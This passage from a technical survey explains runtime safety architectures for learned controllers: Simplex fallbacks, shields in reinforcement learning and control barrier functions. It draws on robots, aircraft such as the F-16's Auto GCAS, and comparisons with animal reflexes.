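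The other main difference is that Brooks's design has no central component that does the job of the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures in the forebrain and midbrain. Their output neurons fire continuously and inhibit the circuits that produce movement. Different brain systems send the basal ganglia signals that compete for control of the muscles. When one signal wins, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting the corresponding movement and keep inhibiting its rivals. On this account, the basal ganglia can "veto" a movement by continuing to inhibit it.

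When many systems compete, a central selector needs much less wiring than direct inhibition between them. If each of n systems must inhibit every other directly, they need n(n − 1) connections. If each has one connection to a central selector and one back, they need only 2n. Ten systems therefore need 90 connections without a selector and 20 with one, and adding an eleventh takes 20 more without a selector but only two more with one.

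Animal experiments also support the idea. When researchers blocked the basal ganglia's output to the superior colliculus in rats, the animals could still locate and bite an object moving among their whiskers, but they seemed unable to stop themselves from turning toward anything that touched the whiskers. This suggests that separate circuits produce and suppress the turning movement.

Other animals had brain damage that cut off the basal ganglia's supply of dopamine, a signaling chemical. At first they made no spontaneous movements. They later recovered enough to walk and eat, but often walked into a corner and stayed there for a long time, still making stepping movements. Prescott and colleagues compare this to a behavior-based robot stuck in a corner, turning left and right repeatedly.

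Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, explains why an animal would need both fixed and flexible priorities. Fixed priorities may work between the levels of the defense system, where a higher level can suppress or adjust a lower one. They do not work between defense, feeding and reproduction, because which of these is most urgent depends on the circumstances.

### Which layer has the last word?

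In subsumption, the higher, newer layer normally has priority. It can replace a lower layer's messages, but a lower layer has no general way to replace those of a higher one. The protective bottom layer therefore keeps working when the layers above it stop sending messages, but it cannot block their commands when they malfunction.

Brooks's argument for robustness covers only the first of these cases. He reasons that a higher layer interferes only by sending messages, so if it fails to produce a result in time, the lower layer's commands get through. This doesn't protect against a higher layer that sends a bad command on time. If Avoid miscalculated and steered toward a wall, its message would suppress Runaway's command to move away, just as a correct message would.

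The halt message in the 1986 robot is an exception. Brooks describes no wire that suppresses it, so Collide can stop a forward movement whichever layer ordered it. In this respect Collide is like the robot arm's braking program. But the exception depends on how Brooks wired this robot, and his rules would let the designer of a new layer suppress the halt message too. Collide also has no proof behind it, and Gat notes that robots of this kind sometimes hit obstacles because the sonar signal bounced off at an angle and never returned.

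In a safety filter, the protective component must be able to override the learned policy, as it can in a Simplex controller. Some engineers who worked with subsumption had the same need. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that "sometimes the low level should override higher levels." Hartley also complained that the higher layers depended on the inner workings of the lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behavior meant redesigning the whole controller.

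A later robotics paper, *Subsumption and fuzzy-logic, experiments in behavior-based control of mobile robots*, describes experiments that reversed the order of priority between the layers. It reports significant improvements in steering around obstacles toward a goal. However, the improved behaviors also blended commands using fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, so the reversal may not have caused the improvements.

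Prescott and Redgrave sketched, but had not built, a robot modeled on the rat's defenses. At the lowest level, a bump sensor would trigger an emergency stop. The next level would use sonar to move away from obstacles, and the one above would learn which places to avoid. The top level would learn to recognize a particular arrangement of obstacles as a goal and then inhibit the avoidance below it. Such inhibition can benefit an animal. Their example is a dental patient, who has to suppress the urge to fight off the dentist. In a machine, however, a learned component could switch off the protection whenever it mistook a hazard for a goal.

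Animals also have low-level circuits that take priority over other behavior. Prescott describes a proposal that a fish's Mauthner cells mainly suppress competing movements and only secondarily start the escape. This would explain why fish can still escape without them. On this view, the cells' very fast fibers keep contradictory commands from reaching the muscles and spoiling the escape. A hindbrain circuit would then briefly override whatever else the fish was doing, so in animals the higher level does not always override the lower one.

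## How does a Simplex controller work, and what does it guarantee?

The Simplex architecture reverses the usual order of priority in subsumption. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, but a small, well-understood program can take over from it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity." Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

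### Using simplicity to control complexity

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that puts a list in order. Bubble sort is a slow method that repeatedly swaps neighboring items, and it is short enough for an engineer to prove that it always works. Suppose the engineer also has a much faster sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct. It is still possible to use the fast program safely:

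1. The fast program gets the list, but a small verified component lets it only rearrange items, not add, delete or change them.
2. A timer allows the fast program as long as it is supposed to need.
3. If the program finishes in time, the verified component reads through the result once to check that it is in order.
4. A result that passes becomes the output. If the result fails or the timer runs out, bubble sort does the job instead.

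The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person sorting by hand could replace that program. The user never waits longer than the timer, the check and bubble sort together. Checking a list of 1,000 items takes only 999 comparisons, while sorting it with bubble sort can take 499,500.

A correct sort is easy to recognize, but Sha points out that it may be impossible to tell whether a control command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still stabilize the system after the command. It rejects any command that might fail this test and accepts the rest, whether or not they are correct. Because the test covers safety and not quality, a robot under Simplex may still take a very inefficient route to its destination.

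Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. Boeing developed the normal one for the 777, and it performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

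### The three parts

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller, such as a learned policy, does the job well but has no proof of safety. The baseline controller is the fallback and can be much less capable. In a vehicle, it might only be able to brake. The decision module is both the monitor and the intervention scheme.

In the original design, engineers verify the fallback and the decision module but treat the advanced controller as a black box. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned policy supplies the capability, but its commands take effect only if the decision module allows them.

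### When to hand over

Physical systems have inertia, so the decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*).

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a precise version of the rule. Let s be the current state and f(s, a) the state one time step after command a. The fallback's command in state s is β(s). The recoverable region R is then the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

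- R contains no unsafe states.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The second condition means that once the fallback takes over inside R, it keeps the system there indefinitely. The decision module must switch whenever the advanced controller's command a would put f(s, a) outside R. It may also switch earlier, but this reduces performance somewhat.

Suppose, for example, that a robot is moving toward a wall at 2 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and the decision module checks its state every 0.1 seconds. The stopping distance from speed v with braking b is v²/(2b), so the robot needs 1 meter to stop from its current speed.

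Leaving the advanced controller in charge until the wall is 1 meter away can cause a crash. Suppose the distance is 1.2 meters and the advanced controller accelerates. By the next check, the robot has traveled 0.205 meters and sped up to 2.1 m/s. It has 0.995 meters left but needs 1.1025 meters to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 0.66 m/s.

The decision module therefore has to allow for the worst command that could take effect before the next check. If the interval between checks is T and the maximum acceleration is a, it must switch when the distance d to the wall is less than

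vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

For this robot, the first two terms come to 0.205 meters and the last to 1.1025 meters, so the robot must switch about 1.31 meters from the wall.

This rule assumes maximum acceleration. A decision module that simulates the command actually proposed can often wait longer:

| Proposed command | Travel before next check | Speed at next check | Distance then needed to stop | Total |
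|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 0.205 m | 2.1 m/s | 1.1025 m | 1.3075 m |
| Hold speed | 0.200 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0000 m | 1.2000 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.190 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.8100 m | 1.0000 m |

At 1.25 meters, simulation would let the robot hold its speed for another step, while the worst-case rule would already have made it brake. Phan and colleagues describe both methods and a third for systems in which one command can lead to several outcomes. In the third, the decision module computes every state the system could reach in one step and switches if any of them is outside R.

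The robot has to switch earlier when checks are less frequent. With half a second between checks, it would have to switch about 2.69 meters from the wall, but more frequent checks use more computing time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses this trade-off with a set of fallbacks, each for a different interval between checks, and a method for switching between them that keeps resource use within a limit.

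### What the guarantee assumes

For a robot that starts in the recoverable region, the guarantee against hitting the wall depends on several assumptions.

- The model has to be correct. Suppose a wet floor reduces the robot's braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s². If it accelerates from 1.3075 meters away and then brakes at the next check, it hits the wall at 1.05 m/s, half the speed it had when it started braking.
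- The sensors have to be good enough. If the distance reading is 10 centimeters too long, the same robot hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. Crenshaw worked with a laboratory fleet of small cars that sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged where they were. In her Simplex version, the camera system also reported how confident it was in each location, and a car stopped if its location was too uncertain.
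- The fallback has to work, and it has to run on time. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it. A single missed check would raise the robot's safe switching distance from 1.31 to 1.63 meters.
- There has to be a safe state to reach. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of such aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes.

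The last requirement can be hard to meet in an insulin pump, because the pump cannot take back a dose. The most its fallback can do is stop delivering insulin, so the decision module has to switch before the patient receives a dose that would later push their blood sugar too low.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after a dangerous command until someone manually turned it back on. That makes sense if the command came from a serious software fault. But a learned policy may be good in most situations and bad in a few, and then one mistake would leave the slower fallback in charge for the rest of the trip.

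Phan and colleagues added a rule for switching back to the learned policy and a way to retrain it while the fallback is in control. They tested both on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and drives on. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 meters. The learned policy gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away. Without the gap between these two distances, control could flip back and forth every fraction of a second.

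While the fallback drives, the learned policy still outputs commands, but they have no effect on the rover. A simulator predicts what each command would have done, and training penalizes those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. Training the policy to copy the fallback would have been simpler, but the policy might also have learned to drive as slowly as the fallback does.

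The rover made 10,000 trips, and the fallback took over in 456 of them. This produced about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then tested the policy without protection from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command on 100 trips and reached the target on 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command on 8 trips and reached the target on 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on the places where the policy had trouble. The obstacles never moved, however, so the test is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in new surroundings.

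The same method worked on a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained policy, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. Retraining doesn't prove that a policy is safe, so the system still needs the decision module and fallback.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combined Neural Simplex with a method that needs less computation to find the switching rule. In a simulated local power grid, the system stayed safe even when an attacker tampered with the learned policy's inputs. The fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

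### A fallback that nobody has verified

Proving that a fallback is safe can be difficult. Mehmood and colleagues note that engineers can calculate a fallback and a switching rule directly if the system and its limits are linear, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. One concentrates on verifying the fallback, the monitor and the switch. The other, which Black-Box Simplex takes, makes no assumptions about the fallback.

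In Black-Box Simplex, the decision module checks one specific plan at each step and always keeps a safe plan in reserve.

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that begins with that command and then tries to keep the system safe. For the robot, this could be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop."
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, and the system can safely repeat its last command forever, this plan replaces the stored one.
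4. If the plan fails or the simulation takes too long, the decision module keeps the old plan and carries out its next command.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that, even if neither controller is correct, the system stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The proof uses induction, like the one for the recoverable region. The stored plan is safe at the start, and only another safe plan can replace it.

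A decision module could satisfy this safety theorem by rejecting everything, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control. That controller's commands must always be recoverable, the fallback must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. When real components fall short of these conditions, as they often will, the system overrides the advanced controller unnecessarily but still prevents accidents.

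In one test, neural networks steered groups of F-16s across a circle. When the networks flew the aircraft alone, two collided. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed in a roundabout-like pattern and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The decision module checks every plan against a model of the aircraft, so that model must be accurate. Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the fallback, but its decision module has much more to compute at run time.

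### Regions that change with the surroundings

A recoverable region that has to hold in all circumstances may be very small, which makes the decision module switch to the fallback too soon. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce these early switches on a wheeled robot for sidewalk deliveries. The robot had to stay within 1 meter of its path, and the sharpness of the path's curves partly determined whether the fallback could return the robot to it.

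The researchers calculated a separate region for each range of curvature in advance, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the regions that apply to it, so it no longer has to allow for a sharp bend when it is on a gentle one.

The robot also had two fallbacks. One could recover from a wider range of positions, and the other usually recovered faster. The advanced controller could stay in charge as long as the robot could still recover using either one. In simulation, this let the robot drift an average of 44 centimeters from the path before an override, compared with 41 and 39 when the fallbacks were used separately.

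The first tests simulated the robot with the same equations that the researchers used to calculate the regions. The decision module looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 meters.

On the physical robot, predicting one step ahead failed, with a largest deviation of between 5.4 and 11.4 meters, depending on the fallback and the curve. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip. When the decision module predicted 10 steps ahead, each fallback on its own kept the robot within the limit, but using both together broke it in 3 of 43 interventions. Only predicting 15 steps ahead was safe in every setup, with a largest deviation of 0.68 meters.

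Two fallbacks did worse here than one, which fits Sha's principle. The violations happened when control went straight to the faster fallback, so they came from a feature that made the trusted part of the system more complicated.

Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive the robot around an urban test track, with the decision module looking 12 steps ahead. The robot stayed within 0.42 meters of its path in all three runs. However, the researchers chose the 12 steps based on experience, not a proof. They suggest adding wheel slip and other missing effects to the model so that future versions can have a proven margin.

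### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, follows the Simplex pattern, with the pilot as the advanced controller. Its fallback is always the same roll and pull-up. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts as soon as the aircraft's predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile. The pull-up, at about five times the force of gravity, continues until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

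Fighter pilots often fly low or dive toward the ground on purpose, so the system would constantly interrupt them if it intervened whenever they got close to the ground. It avoids these nuisance activations by waiting until what the laboratory calls "the last instant." In Simplex terms, it switches very near the edge of the recoverable region, which leaves little room for errors in the aircraft's position or the terrain data.

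The pilot can also override the recovery, according to Defence Blog, so Auto GCAS does not follow the no-bypass rule. An unconscious pilot cannot interfere, but a conscious pilot who misjudges where the ground is could cancel a necessary recovery.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure during development and testing, which ended in 2010. If those were independent trials under realistic conditions, we could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 0.18 percent. But recoveries on the same flight may not be independent, and test flights are not a random sample of real emergencies, so the true rate could be higher.

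The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2013. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it, and Air Combat Command reported a fourth save in May of that year. In May 2020 Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counted 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a company executive's more recent figure of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

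Deciding what counts as a save takes judgment. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which have a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software with all three saves, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. A count of saves also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it is not enough to measure the system's reliability.

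Auto GCAS could save many pilots. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin putting it on two more types of jet.

### Proof and survival as grounds for trust

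Auto GCAS and a startled fish both make a fast, stereotyped movement when danger is close, but we have quite different reasons for trusting them. The difference is clearest when we compare a reflex with a Simplex fallback that has a full proof.

A Simplex fallback is simple so that engineers can prove it works. Sha measures a program's complexity by the number of states someone would have to check. A reflex, by contrast, is short because speed helped animals survive, and even a short pathway can be hard to analyze. For example, many influences act on a fish's Mauthner cells.

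A defense also doesn't have to be reliable for natural selection to favor it. Suppose an inherited defense raises an animal's chance of surviving an attack from 50 to 60 percent. If its drawbacks are small, it will tend to spread, even though 4 in 10 attacks are still fatal. Selection favors a defense that works better than the available alternatives, and all of them may be poor. Selection also acts on the average result over many animals, so it doesn't guarantee any one animal's survival.

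The braking robot is guaranteed not to hit the wall if it can brake at 2 m/s² or more, accelerates at no more than 1 m/s², measures the distance correctly and gets its checks on time. An engineer can test each of these conditions separately. Experimenters can measure how often mice flee from a shadow overhead under particular conditions, but they cannot use those measurements to list conditions under which escape never fails.

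Natural selection has one advantage over proof because it doesn't rely on a model. The delivery robot's equations showed it was safe, but the robot itself veered several meters off its path. The ancestors of today's mice faced real predators using their own eyes and muscles, so selection also tested whatever an engineer might have left out of the equations. But it tested only the conditions in which those ancestors lived.

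In practice, engineers rely on track records as well as proofs. The control laws in the Boeing 777's secondary controller had been in service for decades, and Auto GCAS had made 1,670 recoveries in tests. A track record is closer than a proof to the kind of evidence that supports a reflex, but engineers can count the failures as well as the successes and estimate a failure rate. For an innate defense, we mostly see the descendants of animals that survived, and we don't know how many others had the same defense and died anyway.

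## How does a shield work, and what does it do to learning?

In a Simplex system, engineers usually design the fallback by hand, whereas with a shield, a program works out which actions are safe. A shield can protect a policy from the start of training, when the policy still chooses almost at random. Without a shield, a reinforcement learner has to crash to learn that crashing is bad. Because a shield prevents these crashes, the learner may never learn to avoid them itself.

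### From a safety rule to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Each second, up to 1 liter flows out, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level. The engineers don't know exactly how, so the learner has to find out by trying different levels.

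The engineers first write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step," and here a step is one second. The limits on the water are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A matching formula sets the same rule for opening.

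Next, the engineers need a model of the tank. It can be vague, as long as it includes everything the real tank might do. This one divides the water level into 100 bands of one liter each and lists the bands the level could reach within a second. It leaves out the heater because the safety rule doesn't involve energy. The valve can be in six situations: open or closed, for one second, two seconds or longer. Combining these with the bands gives 600 states. Two more, one for a broken rule and one for behavior the model excludes, bring the total to 602.

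A program then treats these states as positions in a game. One player, the system, opens or closes the valve. The other represents the surroundings and picks any water level the model allows. The system loses if the game reaches the broken-rule state.

The program finds the winning states by working backward from the broken-rule state. It crosses out that state, then every state in which every available action could lead to a crossed-out state, and repeats this second step until no more states can be crossed out. The remaining states are the winning ones. From them the system can stay safe whatever the surroundings do, so they make up the tank's recoverable region. In each winning state, the shield allows every action certain to lead to a winning state and blocks the rest.

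We can check the result for the tank by hand. Any level below 1 or above 99 liters counts as a failure because the model works in one-liter bands. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 liters can drain. Closing it is therefore safe only at 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 liters or more. Once opened, it must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 liters, so opening it is safe only at 99 − 3 × 2 = 93 liters or less. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds.

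Suppose the tank holds 95 liters and the learner tries to open the valve. The shield blocks the action because the level could reach 101 liters in the worst case, even though it might stay at 95 if the inflow is at its slowest and the outflow at its fastest. A valve that has already been open for three seconds can stay open at levels up to about 97 liters, because it can close a second later. The shield therefore has to track the valve's recent history as well as the water level.

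Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a system with this kind of shield never breaks the rule if the model is correct, and that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the model allows a future in which that action leads to a violation that no later action could prevent. A vaguer model allows more such futures, so the shield blocks more actions.

If the real tank does something the model rules out, such as springing a large leak, the guarantee no longer applies. In the game, that case is a win for the system, because no shield can be designed to handle behavior that its model excludes.

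### Before or after the learner

Engineers can put a shield before or after the learner. In preemptive shielding, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. With a closed valve and 95 liters in the tank, the list contains only "close." In post-posed shielding, the learner chooses any action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. If the learner chooses "open" in the same situation, the shield replaces it with "close," and the valve stays closed.

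The tank behaves the same way with either placement, but a preemptive shield needs a learner that can work with a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield can also work with a finished policy that engineers can no longer change, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

When there are many actions, a post-posed shield must also select a safe substitute. It could select one arbitrarily, but Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the learner submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then carries out the first safe action on the list and selects one itself only if the list contains none.

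With post-posed shielding, the training program must also decide how to score an action that the shield blocked. Say the learner proposed "open" at 95 liters, the shield kept the valve closed, and the learner received a good reward in the next second for low energy use. The program can credit that reward to "close" and give "open" a penalty. Or it can credit the reward to both, in which case the learner comes to value "open" at 95 liters as highly as "close." This does no harm while the shield is there, since "open" has the same effect as "close." With either choice, Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield must stay on after training, because even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

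### Early experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several small simulated tasks, and a program computed each shield in seconds.

- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield all found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield it never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
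- In the Atari game Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation of the safety rules but did not change how well the learner played.
- In a maze based on Pac-Man, which Alshiekh and colleagues added in a 2018 conference version, the shielded learner cleared the maze from the first attempt.

In another test, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the learner that ranked three actions, rather than proposing one, and received no penalty for overrides found the best path. The others learned a worse one. Penalizing overrides can therefore make a learner too cautious.

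These tasks favored shields. In the grids, for example, the model of the surroundings was exact. Comparisons in this field can also be unfair. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, reran published experiments on safe reinforcement learning using the original code. In some, the safe method had started from easier positions or had been the only one carefully tuned. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

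### Does a shield stop the learner from finding the best policy?

A reinforcement learning algorithm converges if, with enough experience, it settles on a policy. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms converge under standard conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that such proofs still hold with a shield, because the learner can treat the shield as part of its surroundings. For example, it can learn that opening the valve at 95 liters does nothing, as it would learn any other fact about how the tank works.

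This argument holds only if the shield doesn't change how it picks replacements over time, since otherwise the learner's surroundings would keep changing too. The learner must also have access to whatever the shield's decision depends on. If the tank's learner didn't know how long ago the valve last switched, the same action at the same water level would sometimes work and sometimes not, and the learner couldn't tell why.

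Convergence alone doesn't show that the final policy is as good as it could have been. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is when the safety filter is "perfect", meaning that it always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action is safe here if it is certain to keep the system in the largest possible recoverable region.

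The filter turns every action the policy proposes into a safe one, so the filtered policy can't do better than the best safe policy. Safe actions pass through unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best result any safe policy could achieve. The theorem assumes that training starts inside the recoverable region, that the environment behaves the same way throughout, and that the same filter stays in place after training.

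Oh and colleagues note that calculating a perfect filter becomes impractical when a system has more than six continuous state variables. Their simulated car had over 40 inputs, so they tried two substitutes. One simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and it allowed no violations in any of five repetitions of two driving tasks. The other used a neural network's estimate of which states are safe, and it allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final score was at least as high as with the standard methods.

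The filters helped most when the task rewarded risky driving. In one task, the car earned more by circling quickly inside a square wall, and the simulation-based filter sped up learning considerably. In the other, the car drove to a goal and could often get there without going near an obstacle, so the filters had fewer crashes to prevent and helped less.

### Changing an action as little as possible

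A shield works with a finite list of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. For such systems, engineers often use a control barrier function. According to the definition in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), this is a function h that is positive in safe states and zero on the boundary of the safe set. The filter accepts a command only if it satisfies

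dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at the boundary itself. If a proposed command u breaks this condition, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the command closest to u that satisfies it.

Suppose a light robot that can change speed almost instantly is heading for a wall. Let h be the distance to the wall in meters and α(h) = h. If the robot approaches at v meters per second, dh/dt = −v, so the condition is v ≤ h. Suppose the learned policy always proposes 2 m/s. The filter allows this speed at 3 meters, cuts it to 1 m/s at 1 meter, and cuts it to 0.1 m/s at 10 centimeters. A Simplex controller would let the robot keep its full speed for longer and then brake hard. For a heavy robot, h would also have to account for stopping distance.

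A small correction can let a robot finish a task that a full override would stop. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm picking up a bag whose contents could spill. A filter that switched to the fallback prevented the spill but kept the arm from lifting the bag. A filter based on a control barrier function guided the arm to a safer grip, and it completed the task.

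The smallest correction isn't always the best for learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys and benchmarks three methods. Masking removes unsafe actions from the learner's options, as a preemptive shield does. Replacement substitutes some safe action for an unsafe one. Projection substitutes the closest safe action, as a control barrier function does. Replacement performed best in the benchmark. The paper notes that projection puts the action at the edge of the safe set, and suggests leaving a margin inside it.

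Hamilton and colleagues similarly found that policies generally learned more efficiently with a Simplex filter than with one that made minimal corrections. They attribute this to the Simplex filter intervening only at the last moment, which leaves the learner free to try more things.

### Is the policy still safe without the filter?

Hamilton and colleagues used an ablation study to find out what a policy learns when it trains with a filter. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. They trained 880 policies, ten random seeds for each of 88 setups, and tested the finished policies with the filter on and off.

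One of the three tasks was a simplified, two-dimensional version of spacecraft docking. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from its target and has to arrive within 20 meters of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.41 m/s at 100 meters to 0.24 m/s at 20 meters. The table shows averages for policies trained with both PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and a Simplex filter with a precomputed recoverable region.

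| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps that broke a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for overrides | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, learner credited with the filter's actions | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

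Policies trained with a filter but no penalty for overrides docked almost as often with the filter off as with it on. But with it off, they broke a speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps, compared with half for policies that had never had a filter. The filter had prevented every violation during training, so the policies had no incentive to learn the speed limit. Penalizing each override provided that incentive, and violations nearly disappeared.

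Policies trained with penalties for violations but no filter stayed within the limits about as well, but docked less often. This method requires the learner to break the limits during training, which is fine in a simulator but not with a real spacecraft.

The last method recorded the filter's action as if the learner had chosen it. Policies trained this way never docked, and the filter ended up overriding them at nearly every step. When the researchers used the same method to train policies to balance a pendulum, the pendulum stayed up for all 200 steps with the filter on and for an average of 65 with it off. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the filter intervened so often that the learner could not explore alternatives.

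A penalty did not always prevent dependence. In tests of a different Simplex filter, which simulates the fallback instead of using a precomputed region, unpenalized policies docked 92 percent of the time with the filter and 34 percent without it. For penalized policies, the rates were 73 and 46 percent. But in the three-dimensional version of the task, penalized policies docked about 90 percent of the time with or without the filter. The result also varied with the random seed, so two policies trained the same way could differ in how much they needed the filter.

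These results come mostly from PPO. Agents trained with SAC, the study's other algorithm, rarely docked under any training method, partly because the task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind.

### Remove the filter or keep it?

Later researchers have either tried to train policies that are safe without the filter or assumed that the filter will always be there.

*CBF-RL* (2025) takes the first approach. It trained policies using a control barrier function as a filter, with or without an added reward for safe behavior, and tested them in 1,000 random simulated environments. Policies trained with only the filter did well when it was on but much worse when it was off. Policies trained with both the filter and the reward could reach the goal without the filter. This agrees with Hamilton and colleagues' finding that policies learn safety from a filter more reliably when the reward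 also reflects safety.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, intend to keep the filter, but they still penalize overrides. Their penalty depends on the size of the correction:

reward − α‖proposed action − corrected action‖²

Here α is a fixed weight, so doubling a correction quadruples the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the method on a real miniature drone. A policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, because it had never learned to deal with the corrections. A policy trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and accurately. They acknowledge that a policy can become dependent on the filter, but they don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on.

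Two recent papers also keep the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and compete with the same filter, and their policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Policies can learn this without a separate penalty if overrides make winning harder. In the docking task, overrides evidently didn't hinder the policies much, because those trained without a penalty triggered an average of 242 overrides per run.

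*FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward and trains the filter alongside the policy. As the policy changes, recent experience may contain fewer examples of danger, and the filter could lose its ability to recognize it. FAITH therefore keeps old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations for the filter to learn from.

A filter can also make a policy better at its task. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained policies to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save communication. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait on all three tasks. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, it fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds. But the researchers removed both together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

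If the filter might fail or later be removed, engineers should train the policy to avoid danger by itself. If the filter will always be there, Oh and colleagues' theorem suggests that they can train the policy without regard to safety and lose no performance. However, the policy will then offer no protection if the filter's model is wrong.

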